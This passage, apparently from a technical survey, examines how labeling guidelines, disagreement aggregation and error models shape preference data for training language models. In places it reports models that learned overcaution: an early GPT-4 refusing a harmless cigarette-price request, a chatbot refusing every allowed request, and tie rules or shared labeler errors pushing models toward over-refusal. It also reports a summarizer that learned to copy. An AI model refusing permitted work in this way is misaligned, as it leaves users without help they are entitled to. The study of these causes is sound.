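Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by having 60 crowd workers label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They chose hard cases, posts on which three earlier labelers had split two to one. One group of 20 said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members. The table includes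 Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labelers.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

A kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, so 73.9% is only slightly better than chance. The short definition didn't improve agreement. The workers who had it also didn't differ systematically from the own-view group in which posts they disagreed about, so Röttger and colleagues conclude that these workers tended to fall back on their personal views. The 93.7% agreement shows that people with detailed guidelines applied much the same rule, but not that they applied it as its writers intended.

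InstructGPT's final guideline was prescriptive for easy comparisons but closer to descriptive for borderline ones, where labelers chose the output they would rather get themselves. Labelers are most likely to disagree about these borderline comparisons. Röttger and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose one approach, because a mixed dataset neither surveys opinion properly nor applies one rule consistently.

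No prescriptive guideline covers every case, so labelers must sometimes use their own judgment. A descriptive guideline doesn't define correct answers, so a careless label looks just like an unusual opinion.

Which items labelers disagree on also depends on how the developer collects the labels. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev labeled the same RLHF data several times, varying whether labelers rated responses one at a time or chose between two, and whether the labelers were people or language models. Overall agreement stayed about the same, but the disagreements largely fell on different items, and very few items were ambiguous under every condition. A developer therefore can't eliminate disagreement just by finding and deleting ambiguous items.

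### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Labels can also mislead when every labeler answers correctly, if the developer uses the answers for a different question. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues demonstrated this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's dog rules, and a forum's comment rules. Each code banned three features. A meal broke the policy if it was high in sugar, had a significant amount of fried food, or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.

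The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code and had 20 crowd workers label each item in each experimental condition. In the feature condition, workers never saw the rule and said only whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the rule condition, workers read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their verdict.

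People's answers in the feature condition produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two conditions gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the individual meals, and on 63% of the meals that people in the feature condition had disagreed about.

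The effect on individual comments was much weaker. Only 3.5% of them received significantly different verdicts, which could be chance because the test allows up to 5% false alarms. The average difference across all comments was still statistically significant.

Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap between the feature and rule conditions. People in the feature condition might have lacked context, so the researchers told another group, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school, but the gap remained. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong verdict could harm someone, while a wrong factual answer only misdescribes the item. They didn't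 test this explanation directly.

They then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct verdicts on violations. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and found too many violations. On average, accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20–40% label noise or removing 50–95% of the training data.

This comparison favors the models trained on direct verdicts, because the answer key was also made of direct verdicts. This is fair if the aim is to reproduce how people enforce a rule. If a school wanted its sugar limit applied literally, the feature labels might be better.

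A developer could make a similar mistake in AI safety training by asking labelers whether a response contains medical advice, then treating every "yes" as a violation of a policy against dangerous advice. A model trained on those labels might refuse too much, even though every labeler had followed the instructions. However, Balagopalan and colleagues didn't study chatbot responses. The closest material they used was comments, which showed one of the smaller effects.

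They call the feature labels "descriptive", which can cause confusion because they don't mean that labelers gave personal opinions. They also class both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive, since they consider whether a post is hate speech to be a factual question, separate from whether it breaks a platform's policy.

### When the guideline is at fault

Labelers can pick up an unintended rule from the examples in their instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks for which crowd workers had written the test items. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one word pattern. The same pattern appeared in 60.5% of the items the workers wrote.

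In one task, about the duration of events, all three examples began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions. Many questions about duration would start that way anyway, so Parmar and colleagues tested the effect of the examples by asking graduate students to write questions with and without them. "How long" accounted for 38% of the questions written without examples and 68% of those written with them. In another task, "what is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. Only ten people took part, but the increases are large.

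The workers broke no instruction by imitating the examples, but the benchmarks tested a narrower skill than their creators intended. Models trained on the full data scored about 7% higher on items with the pattern than on the rest, and for larger models the gap was 3%. The study concerns written questions, not ratings, so it is only suggestive for preference data. If the better response in every guideline example happened to be the longer one, labelers might well learn to prefer longer responses.

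Instructions can also leave out something labelers need to know. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment at OpenAI in which labelers ranked responses to messages about self-harm. Some labelers favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. Mu and colleagues give this as an example of labelers having to rely on their own biases because instructions are underspecified. They add that fixing such problems often means relabeling the data or collecting more, which is slow and expensive.

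In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that after RLHF, its models sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests. An early version of GPT-4, for instance, declined to help a user find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI wrote that such behavior can arise "when instructions to labelers were underspecified" during the collection of reward model data, but did not estimate how much of it had this cause. One gap in the instructions could cause both problems, because if a guideline doesn't specify which requests to refuse, some labelers will reward a refusal that others would mark down.

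Sometimes the missing detail is the meaning of an ordinary word such as "helpful", as Ghafouri and colleagues pointed out. Suppose a user whose father has just died asks what to do about his bank account. One response lists every legal step, another offers sympathy and says the bank can wait a week, and a third gives the phone number of the bank's bereavement team. Three labelers with different ideas of helpfulness could each choose a different response, and each could make the same choice again a month later.

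A repeat test would give all three labelers a perfect score, but it measures only stability. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) distinguishes stability from reproducibility and accuracy. A labeling process is stable if similar items get similar labels early and late in the project. It is reproducible if different labelers working from the same documents produce the same results. It is accurate if the labels follow the guideline and achieve the desired outcome.

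Comparing the three labelers' answers would reveal where their readings differed, but not a misreading that all three shared. To find a shared misreading, the developer would have to compare their labels with its own or ask the labelers for their reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which part of the guideline a labeler used for each item. Almost all labeling projects lose this information. Recording it takes extra time, and a labeler could choose by instinct and find a rule to cite afterwards, but the record would at least show when two labelers had relied on different rules.

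### How conflicting labels become one

Adjudication is possible only when an item has more than one label. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, only about 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a pool shared with other labelers.

Klie and colleagues surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported that people had labeled or checked the data. Dataset creators mostly settled disagreements by majority vote. Only three datasets used probabilistic aggregation, a statistical way of combining labels. They judged overall quality management subpar in 30% of the papers they assessed. The survey covers published datasets, and AI companies may handle private preference data differently.

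A hypothetical preference pair based on the hotline case shows how the methods differ. A user in distress hasn't said where he lives. Response A gives a US hotline number, while Response B asks for his location and explains how to find a local service. Two labelers choose A and one chooses B.

A majority vote records A. Voting works well when people make independent mistakes. If three labelers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

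0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%. But if all three labelers misread the same 20% of items, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. If they all misread the same 10%, and each makes enough independent mistakes on the other items to bring their total error rate to 20%, the vote is right about 87% of the time. Adding more labelers with the same misreading could not raise that above 90%.

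Voting can make labels worse. If 60% of labelers would choose the US hotline, a majority vote among three labelers picks it 65% of the time, and a majority vote among nine picks it 73% of the time.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides the best measurement for preference data. On comparisons with enough labels, taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labelers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, the arithmetic above would predict 81%. The shortfall could come from misreadings the labelers shared or from mistakes by the researchers, who agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

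If every comparison had a right answer and everyone, including the researchers, made mistakes independently, the agreement rates would imply that the researchers were right about 84% of the time, single labelers 82% and the three-person vote 92%. The vote would then agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the 77% that OpenAI observed. The measured gain of five points may therefore understate how much voting improved the labels. These estimates are rough because some comparisons had no single right answer and the agreement rates come from different samples.

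The evidence of shared errors is clearer for AI judges. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. A majority vote of three top judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the judges tended to fail on the same cases. In 99% of cases, at least one judge in the whole pool was right, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

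A vote also needs a rule for ties, which can occur when the number of labelers is even or when "equally good" is an option. The developer can ask another person, drop the item, choose at random or set a default. Suppose two labelers check texts for a safety dataset, and each independently mislabels 10% of the safe texts and 10% of the unsafe ones. If a tie counts as unsafe, 19% of the safe texts and 1% of the unsafe texts get the wrong label. If a tie counts as safe, the figures swap. The labelers are equally accurate in both cases, so the tie rule alone determines whether a model trained on the labels leans towards over-refusal or towards missing harmful text.

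Dropping ties also makes labelers look more consistent, as it did in the MT-Bench study. OpenAI's agreement rates for summaries exclude every comparison where the labeler or the researcher had no preference.

Discussion would probably help with the hotline pair, because the labeler who chose B could point out that the number is for a US service. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on summary comparisons they had discussed, much more often than in the main sample, but the comparisons were different, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of discussion. Discussion is also too slow for a large dataset. OpenAI made better use of it at the start of the project, when the researchers talked through disagreements with a few labelers and then drafted instructions for everyone else.

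Another option is to send disagreements to experts. To build the answer key for *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues had three people independently label each of 1,128 recordings of agents at work. The labelers were computer science graduate students who had practiced using the software, and they had to explain their labels in writing. All three agreed on 75% of the recordings. Two senior reviewers then examined each of the other 282 together and decided the label, and they could overrule the majority. The team discarded 109 recordings because of quality problems, leaving 1,019.

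Sun and colleagues also settled one kind of dispute in advance. They required labelers to mark an attempt as a failure if the agent gave the correct answer without obtaining or verifying it on the computer. Without this rule, two careful labelers could easily have disagreed about how to mark a lucky guess.

The whole process, including a later check of difficult cases, took about 800 hours, or 43 minutes per recording. The published counts don't show how often the senior reviewers overruled the majority, so it is unclear how much better the results were than a simple vote. If the three labelers made mistakes independently and agreed unanimously on 75% of the recordings, each was right about 91% of the time and the majority was wrong on about 27 recordings.

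Escalation also misses mistakes that every labeler makes, since a unanimous label never reaches the expert. When the team rechecked 373 recordings for a harder version of the benchmark, it found that 18 had been labeled wrong. The labelers had disagreed on only 282 recordings, so at least 91 of the 373 had unanimous labels, and all three labelers may have agreed on some of the 18 wrong ones.

An expert can settle one hotline pair by choosing B, but labelers will keep choosing A in other pairs until someone changes the guideline. The developer could add a rule that crisis advice must be usable wherever the user lives. In the hate speech experiment, people with detailed guidelines agreed 21 percentage points more often than people with a short definition. In OpenAI's project, voting raised agreement with researchers by only five points, although the tasks and measures differed too much to compare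 the two results directly.

Klie and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot that contains as many difficult cases as possible. After each batch, the developer measures quality and, if necessary, revises the guideline or retrains the labelers. Researchers who label the pilot themselves may not notice gaps in the guideline, because they know things it doesn't mention. A major revision may require relabeling earlier batches, or the dataset will contain labels made under two different rules. Few of the papers in the survey mentioned a pilot study or repeated rounds of revision.

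### Should developers keep the disagreement?

All of these methods normally produce a single label. Röttger and colleagues warn that, when labelers are reporting their own views, this hides useful information and may discard minority opinions. They cite research showing that labelers who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If most labelers aren't Black, a majority vote could make that rating the final label.

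Ouyang and colleagues similarly say of InstructGPT that collecting several labels per example could reveal where labelers disagree, and therefore where a single model is unlikely to suit all of them. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, they suggest developers may want to give more weight to labelers from that group. A simple majority vote can't do this because it counts every labeler equally.

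Keeping individual labels can also improve predictions. Röttger and colleagues cite work on abuse detection in which models that learned from each labeler separately did better than models trained on one merged label per item, even at predicting a single label.

The main argument for resolving disagreements is that some questions have right answers. If two of ten labelers approve a dangerous dose of ibuprofen, they have made a mistake, and the model shouldn't learn it as a minority perspective. A company that enforces a content policy also needs the policy to mean the same thing for every user.

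A few labels per item are a poor measure of a population's opinions. If a fifth of the population holds some view, there is a 51% chance that none of three randomly chosen labelers holds it. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative sample would take dozens or even hundreds of people per item. They mention one study with 641 labelers, but it covered only 15 texts. Dsouza and Kovatchev's results suggest that a 60–40 split might also change if the developer asked the question in a different format.

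Keeping labelers' disagreement in the training data doesn't necessarily give the minority any influence over the finished model. If 70% of labelers prefer Response A to Response B, the standard formula scores A 0.85 points higher. The policy then learns to favor higher-scoring responses like A. Although the score gap reflects a moderate preference, the 30% who preferred B may never see a response like it. Giving them one would require a separate decision, such as letting users choose a style.

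How a developer should handle disagreement depends on what it asked the labelers. It should resolve disagreements about facts or clear rules, and keep those about taste if it wants to know what people like. If the guideline doesn't settle the question, the disagreement is most useful to the person who can rewrite the guideline, and an automatic majority vote may prevent that person from seeing it. In all of these cases, it makes sense to store the individual labels alongside the final one, because they can't be recovered from the majority label.

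## How are labeling errors modeled mathematically?

A developer that keeps individual labels can use them to estimate how often labelers make mistakes, then adjust its training to compensate. To do this it needs an error model, a formula for the chance of each recorded label given the correct one. The simplest error models give every label the same chance of being wrong. More realistic ones let that chance vary with the labeler or the item, but fitting them takes more data. None of them can detect a mistake that every labeler makes, unless the developer has correct answers from another source.

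### One flip rate for every label

Suppose a share p of labelers who follow the guideline would choose Response A over Response B. The simplest error model adds a flip rate, e, the chance that a labeler records the opposite of that choice. A labeler can record A in two ways: by preferring A and not slipping, or by preferring B and slipping. The share of labels for A is therefore:

observed share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

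Suppose error-free labels would favor response A over response B with probability p = 0.8, and each label is flipped at random with probability e = 0.2. The observed share favoring A is then 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two reward scores is the logarithm of the odds that A is preferred. Error-free labels would give a gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, while the noisy labels give ln(0.68 / 0.32), or 0.75. With enough labels, A still gets the higher score for any e below 0.5, because random flips at those rates move the share towards 50% but not past it.

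Large gaps shrink more than small ones, so the developer can't fully compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model, as they could if every gap shrank by the same proportion. Even if no careful labeler would choose B, A would get only 80% of the labels, which puts B 1.39 points behind. A response that 80% of careful labelers would reject ends up 0.75 points behind, so the difference between the two gaps understates how much worse B is.

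Flipped labels also no longer fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose A leads B by 1.39 points and B leads C by 1.39, so that A leads C by 2.77 and should win 94% of the time. With a flip rate of 0.2, the labels favor A over B 68% of the time, B over C 68%, and A over C 76%, which imply leads of 0.75, 0.75 and 1.18. The first two leads add up to 1.51, not 1.18, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons. In principle, a developer could work out the flip rate e from this misfit, but only if people's real preferences follow the formula exactly, and they may not.

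This error model describes a labeler who judges correctly but records the wrong answer at a constant rate, for example by occasionally clicking the wrong button. It doesn't cover labelers who lose concentration on long responses or always pick the longer response.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the single flip rate to correct the training itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A response's score is how much more likely the policy makes it than the starting model does:

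score = β log(policy's probability / starting model's probability)

Here β is a constant that the developer chooses. The loss is the usual −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected).

The aim is a new loss that, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss the correct labels would have given. Call the loss on the correct label L₁ and the loss on the wrong one L₀. The developer sees only the recorded label, so the natural thing to try is a mixture: a times the loss on the recorded label, plus b times the loss on its reverse. With probability 1 − e the recorded label is correct and the mixture is aL₁ + bL₀. With probability e it is wrong and the mixture is aL₀ + bL₁. The average is:

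[a(1 − e) + be] L₁ + [ae + b(1 − e)] L₀

For this to equal L₁, the first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − e) / (1 − 2e) and b = −e / (1 − 2e), so:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on recorded label − e × loss on reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

In the ibuprofen example, where the better response was two points ahead, the correct label had a loss of 0.13 and the wrong one 2.13. With an error rate e of 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. Labelers record the correct label 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, which equals the original loss on the correct label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same correction works for training a reward model.

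Training on noisy labels requires more data, and the amount rises steeply as the flip rate e approaches 0.5. For a simplified class of policies, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that training needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to give the same guarantee. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. At 0.5 the formula divides by zero, which is correct because each label is then a coin toss.

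The developer also has to know e. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known in their proof, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-out data. A wrong value can badly distort the result. If the true rate is 0.2 but the developer assumes 0.3, the correction turns the observed 0.68 into (0.68 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 0.95, and the gap becomes 2.94 instead of 1.39. If the developer assumes 0.35, the implied share is 110%, and training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening the gap.

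Even with the right e, the corrected loss on any single label keeps falling as the policy assigns that label a higher probability. A policy large enough to memorize a dataset with one label per pair could therefore keep lowering its loss by fitting every recorded label, including the wrong ones. The proof rules this out by limiting the size of the policy's parameters.

A more cautious alternative, conservative DPO, adds the two losses instead of subtracting: (1 − e) times the loss on the recorded label plus e times the loss on its reverse. This keeps the fitted gap from growing without limit, but it doesn't undo the errors and in effect applies the flip rate a second time. In the example, it would fit a share of 0.61 and a gap of 0.44, which is further from the correct 1.39 than with no correction at all. Its main use is to keep a policy from fitting any one label too strongly.

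A third option is to build the flips into the predicted probability and minimize −log[(1 − e)σ(gap) + eσ(−gap)]. The average value of this loss differs from that of the loss on correct labels, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues count it as biased too. With enough labels, though, its minimum is still in the right place, because 1.39 is the gap that makes the predicted share 0.68.

### Different errors for different labelers

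A model with a single flip rate gives every labeler the same error rate and treats missing an unsafe text as being as likely as flagging a safe one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) dropped both assumptions. It showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records for which nobody knew the true answer.

Their model gives each labeler a confusion matrix, a table with the chance of each recorded label for each true category. If texts are either safe or unsafe, two error rates describe each labeler, which are the share of unsafe texts they miss and the share of safe texts they flag. The model assumes that, among texts of the same true category, labelers make mistakes independently of one another.

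Here are invented labels from three people on 30 texts:

| Ana | Ben | Cara | Number of texts | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 9 | unsafe |
| safe | unsafe | unsafe | 1 | unsafe |
| safe | safe | unsafe | 8 | safe |
| safe | unsafe | safe | 4 | safe |
| safe | safe | safe | 8 | safe |

The estimation goes as follows:

1. Guess the true labels. The majority vote gives 10 unsafe texts and 20 safe ones.
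2. Estimate each labeler's errors against those guesses. Ana misses 1 of the 10 unsafe texts and flags no safe ones. Ben and Cara miss nothing, but Ben flags 4 of the 20 safe texts (20%) and Cara flags 8 (40%).
3. Re-estimate the labels. Take the one text that only Ana called safe. The weight for "unsafe" is 10/30 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.033, and the weight for "safe" is 20/30 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.053. The chance that the text is unsafe is therefore 0.033 / (0.033 + 0.053), or 38%.
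4. Repeat from step 2, counting that text as 38% unsafe and 62% safe. The chance falls to 17%, then 8%, and carries on towards zero.

The procedure has overturned a two-to-one vote, which is reasonable because if Ben and Cara flag safe texts that often, they should both flag the same one by chance once or twice in 20. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a similar example, in which two of three labelers choose a category that has only an 11% probability of being correct.

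But the result depends on the mistakes being independent. If the text contained a coded threat that Ben and Cara recognized and Ana didn't, the labels would be the same, and the procedure would still classify the text as safe.

This repeated guessing is called expectation-maximization (EM). Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure", and Toloka, a labeling company, still includes their method in a software library. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that a labeler who says "unsafe" 90% of the time regardless of the text has no effect on the result, and that one who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. If too many labelers are always wrong, however, the method can't tell correct labels from incorrect ones. Passonneau and Carpenter saw no sign of this in their data, which had up to 25 labels per item.

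Preference data often has only one label per pair, so there is no second label to compare it with. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, get around this by linking comparisons through the scores of the items in them. If other people's choices put A above B and B above C, a labeler who prefers C to A looks less reliable, even if nobody else compared that pair. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each labeler k a reliability ηₖ, the chance of agreeing with the true preference:

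P(labeler k chooses A) = ηₖ σ(gap) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(−gap)

This is the flip-rate model with a separate flip rate, 1 − ηₖ, for each labeler. A perfect labeler has a reliability ηₖ of 1, and one who clicks at random has 0.5. A labeler who reads the rating scale backwards has a reliability near 0, and the formula in effect reverses her labels.

To fit the model, Chen and colleagues hold the reliabilities fixed while estimating the scores, then hold the scores fixed while estimating the reliabilities, and repeat. The starting point matters because the procedure can settle on a poor answer. They suggest starting by treating every labeler as fully reliable if most labelers are good, and otherwise using gold items. If no expert can supply gold items, a pair can be treated as gold when more than ten people have labeled it and at least 90% agree. However, any misreading those people share then becomes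 part of the standard for judging everyone else.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead multiply the gap by the labeler's trust level, t: P = σ(t × gap). Trust is 1 for a reliable labeler, 0 for one who chooses at random and −1 for one whose preferences are reversed. Suppose a labeler picks the better response 68% of the time on a pair where a reliable labeler would pick it 80% of the time. On an easier pair, where a reliable labeler would pick it 98% of the time, Crowd-BT predicts 79% for this labeler and the trust formula predicts 89%. Crowd-BT therefore suits labelers who are equally careless on every pair, while the trust formula suits those who try but struggle with close calls.

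Both formulas assume there is one correct set of scores. If 70% of labelers like short answers, 30% like detailed ones, and the guideline allows either, the 30% will look unreliable or even reversed. The developer would then discount a legitimate preference or count it as a vote for the other side. Ignoring who gave each label also has a drawback. *PEBS* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on pooled labels fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual one. Reliability weighting makes most sense when the guideline is meant to produce one answer.

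### Errors that depend on the item

Some items are harder than others, and some invite a particular mistake. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, let the error rate depend on the item, x. Ordinary training then minimizes the average, across items, of:

(1 − e(x)) × loss against the correct label + e(x) × loss against wrong labels

Where the error rate e(x) is above one half, the wrong labels have more influence than the correct ones. An average error rate does not show where this happens. If labelers are wrong 5% of the time on three-quarters of the items and 65% of the time on the rest, the average is 20%. A quarter of the rankings then reverse, but a model with a single flip rate of 20% would predict that none do.

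For a worked example, suppose the shorter of two answers is better under the guideline, and careful labelers choose it 60% of the time. A quarter of labelers always choose the longer answer, whatever it says. The shorter answer's share is:

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.45

The reward gap should be 0.41 in favor of the shorter answer, but it is 0.20 in favor of the longer one. Collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to wrongly pick the longer answer. The chance that the majority picks the shorter answer is about 16% with 101 labels and below 0.1% with 1,001.

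The shortcut changes only 15% of the labels, since the people taking it would otherwise have chosen the shorter answer 60% of the time. If 15% of labels had flipped at random instead, the shorter answer's share would have been 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, and it would still have won. The same number of altered labels can therefore preserve or reverse the ranking, depending on whether they all change in the same direction.

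Correcting for random flips doesn't help here. With a flip rate e of 0.15, the correction moves the share from 0.45 to (0.45 − 0.15) / 0.7, or 0.43, which is even further from 0.60. The correction always moves a share away from 50%, so it widens the lead of whichever answer is ahead.

A minority of labelers can reverse the ranking by always choosing the longer answer. If careful labelers favor the shorter answer by 60 to 40, the ranking reverses once more than a sixth of all labelers take this shortcut. If careful labelers favor it by 80 to 20, the threshold is three-eighths. On pairs where the longer answer really is better, the shortcut raises that answer's share from 60% to 70% if a quarter of labelers take it, which makes the labels look better than they are.

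A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can put it into the error model. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier method, FactorBT, in which a labeler judges on merit with some probability, m, and otherwise goes by irrelevant features:

P(A preferred to B) = m σ(gap) + (1 − m) σ(b × feature)

If the feature is +1 when A is longer and −1 when B is longer, m = 0.75 with a large b reproduces the example. But FactorBT is for features that the developer already knows are irrelevant, such as which side of the screen a response appears on. Length is harder to handle, because extra detail sometimes makes an answer better.

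Another method, BARP, gives each labeler a personal bias that adds points to every item in some group, such as long answers. The labels show only how biased labelers are compared with each other. If one point is added to the true score of every long answer and subtracted from every labeler's bias towards long answers, all the predictions stay the same. The labels therefore can't show which labeler, if any, has no bias.

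A developer that doesn't know what causes the errors can try to learn their pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate each label's flip probability from the content and from how the two responses relate to each other. Pan and colleagues leave out some of the labels that conflict with those on similar texts, and they describe learning from item-dependent errors as an open problem. They also ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer and 48% in SHP, both labeled by people. A flag doesn't prove an error, and the SHP figure may partly reflect how hard those preferences are to predict. If 48% were a true random flip rate, correcting for it would take about 500 times as much data.

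Labelers' ratings of how strongly they prefer a response also give a clue to how reliable each label is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes soft labels, a method that might treat "significantly better" as 95% certain and "negligibly better" as 65% certain. This is the conservative loss with a flip rate of 5% for the strongest ratings and 35% for the weakest. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick these numbers by hand, and propose learning from the data how large a reward gap has to be before labelers move from one rating to the next. Neither approach is designed to catch a labeler who misunderstands the scale. If she enters the most extreme rating by mistake, soft labels treat her as 95% certain.

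### What the labels alone cannot show

Different mixtures of preference and error can produce exactly the same labels, so collecting more labels of the same kind can't show which mixture is real. Cai and Li (2025) give a simple case in *Users as Annotators*, which studies chatbot users, rather than paid labelers, who choose between answers from two models. Each user has an attentiveness level between 0 and 1, equal to 1 − 2e in the flip-rate formula. Suppose a user picks model A 60% of the time. She may be fully attentive, with A better on 60% of prompts, or A may be better on every prompt and her attentiveness only 0.2, since 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) is also 0.6.

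Cai and Li avoid this problem by assuming that the developer knows how often A is better, and suggest that experts could estimate it from a few tens of labels. That may be too few. With 50 expert labels and a true rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the estimate could easily come out at 50%. At 50%, attentive and inattentive users are expected to pick A equally often, so the developer can't infer attentiveness from their choices.

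The trust formula has a similar problem, because its predictions don't change if every trust level halves and every reward gap doubles. Shejole and colleagues therefore fix the scale of the rewards. This lets the developer compare labelers with each other, but not measure how careful they are as a group.

A more serious ambiguity is that the whole ranking can be reversed. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show that reversing the sign of every reward and every trust level leaves the predictions unchanged. The model therefore can't distinguish a reliable majority with a few saboteurs from a few reliable labelers among many saboteurs.

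In tests with simulated labelers, the reward model started with all its scores at zero. With three reliable labelers and one reversed labeler, the method found the right ranking in all 200 runs. With one reliable labeler and three reversed ones, it found the wrong ranking every time. When training started from large random scores instead, it found the right ranking in 36% and 62.5% of runs, respectively. The starting point mattered so much because the labels fit both rankings equally well. Starting from zero amounts to assuming that most labelers are right.

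The method can flip the correct labels even when the majority isn't malicious. If three of four labelers read the rating scale backwards, it will flip the labels of the one who read it properly. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the labels determine everything else about the rewards and trust levels, apart from scale and a constant, but only if shared comparisons link the labelers. When each pair goes to one person, the only link between labelers is that the reward model scores every response with the same parameters. Hosseini and colleagues say this helps training but don't claim that it guarantees a unique answer.

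The hardest case is an error that all labelers share. Suppose a guideline permits ordinary household advice, but every labeler marks any text that mentions bleach as unsafe. Because the labelers all agree, Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that nobody makes mistakes. But the labels would be the same whether these texts were unsafe and the error rate was 0, or they were safe and the error rate was 1. A model trained on these labels would probably learn to over-refuse, and no calculation on the labels alone could identify the cause.

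The developer needs an answer from someone other than the labelers, such as the known answer to a gold item or a check by whoever wrote the rule. Gold items help only if they include the kind of case that causes the mistake. If the correct response is also the longer one in every gold item, labelers who always pick the longer response will get a perfect score.

### Answers with no preference behind them

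All of these formulas start from a correct label or a real preference and add errors to it. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that people gave very different scores to the same text, object that some answers don't reflect any real preference. They accept that richer error models could fit inconsistent data, but argue that such models treat all bad answers as varying amounts of the same noise, although each kind needs a different remedy. They would drop or down-weight answers from people with no opinion, ask better questions where people make up a preference on the spot, and fix the task where it confuses people.

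An error model can represent an answer with no preference behind it as a label with a flip rate of 0.5 or a trust level of zero, which has no effect on the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts can be said to have a weak preference, which may be worth training on. They argue that standard noise models work poorly when errors are lopsided, such as when inconsistent raters are more permissive about harm. This is a fair criticism of models with a single flip rate, but Dawid and Skene's method already gives each labeler separate rates for missing harm and for seeing it where there is none.

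Still, the objection is right about ordinary preference data. If labels split evenly between A and B, half the labelers may firmly prefer A and the other half B, or none of them may have a preference. An error model could tell these cases apart only if the same people judged the same pair more than once, and large preference datasets rarely contain such repeats.

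## How have labelers' shortcuts and gaps in their instructions shaped trained models?

OpenAI has documented two cases in which gaps in its labelers' instructions helped produce a badly behaved model. A summarizer learned to copy sentences instead of summarizing, and a chatbot learned to refuse every allowed request in a test set. Some of the summarizer's labelers may have taken shortcuts, but both models could have learned these behaviors even if every labeler had followed the instructions. There is also good evidence that labelers overlook factual errors in confident answers, though it is less clear how much this has made trained models overconfident.

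### The summarizer that copied

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human judgments for each task. They told labelers to mark down information that wasn't in the source, but didn't tell them to mark down copying.

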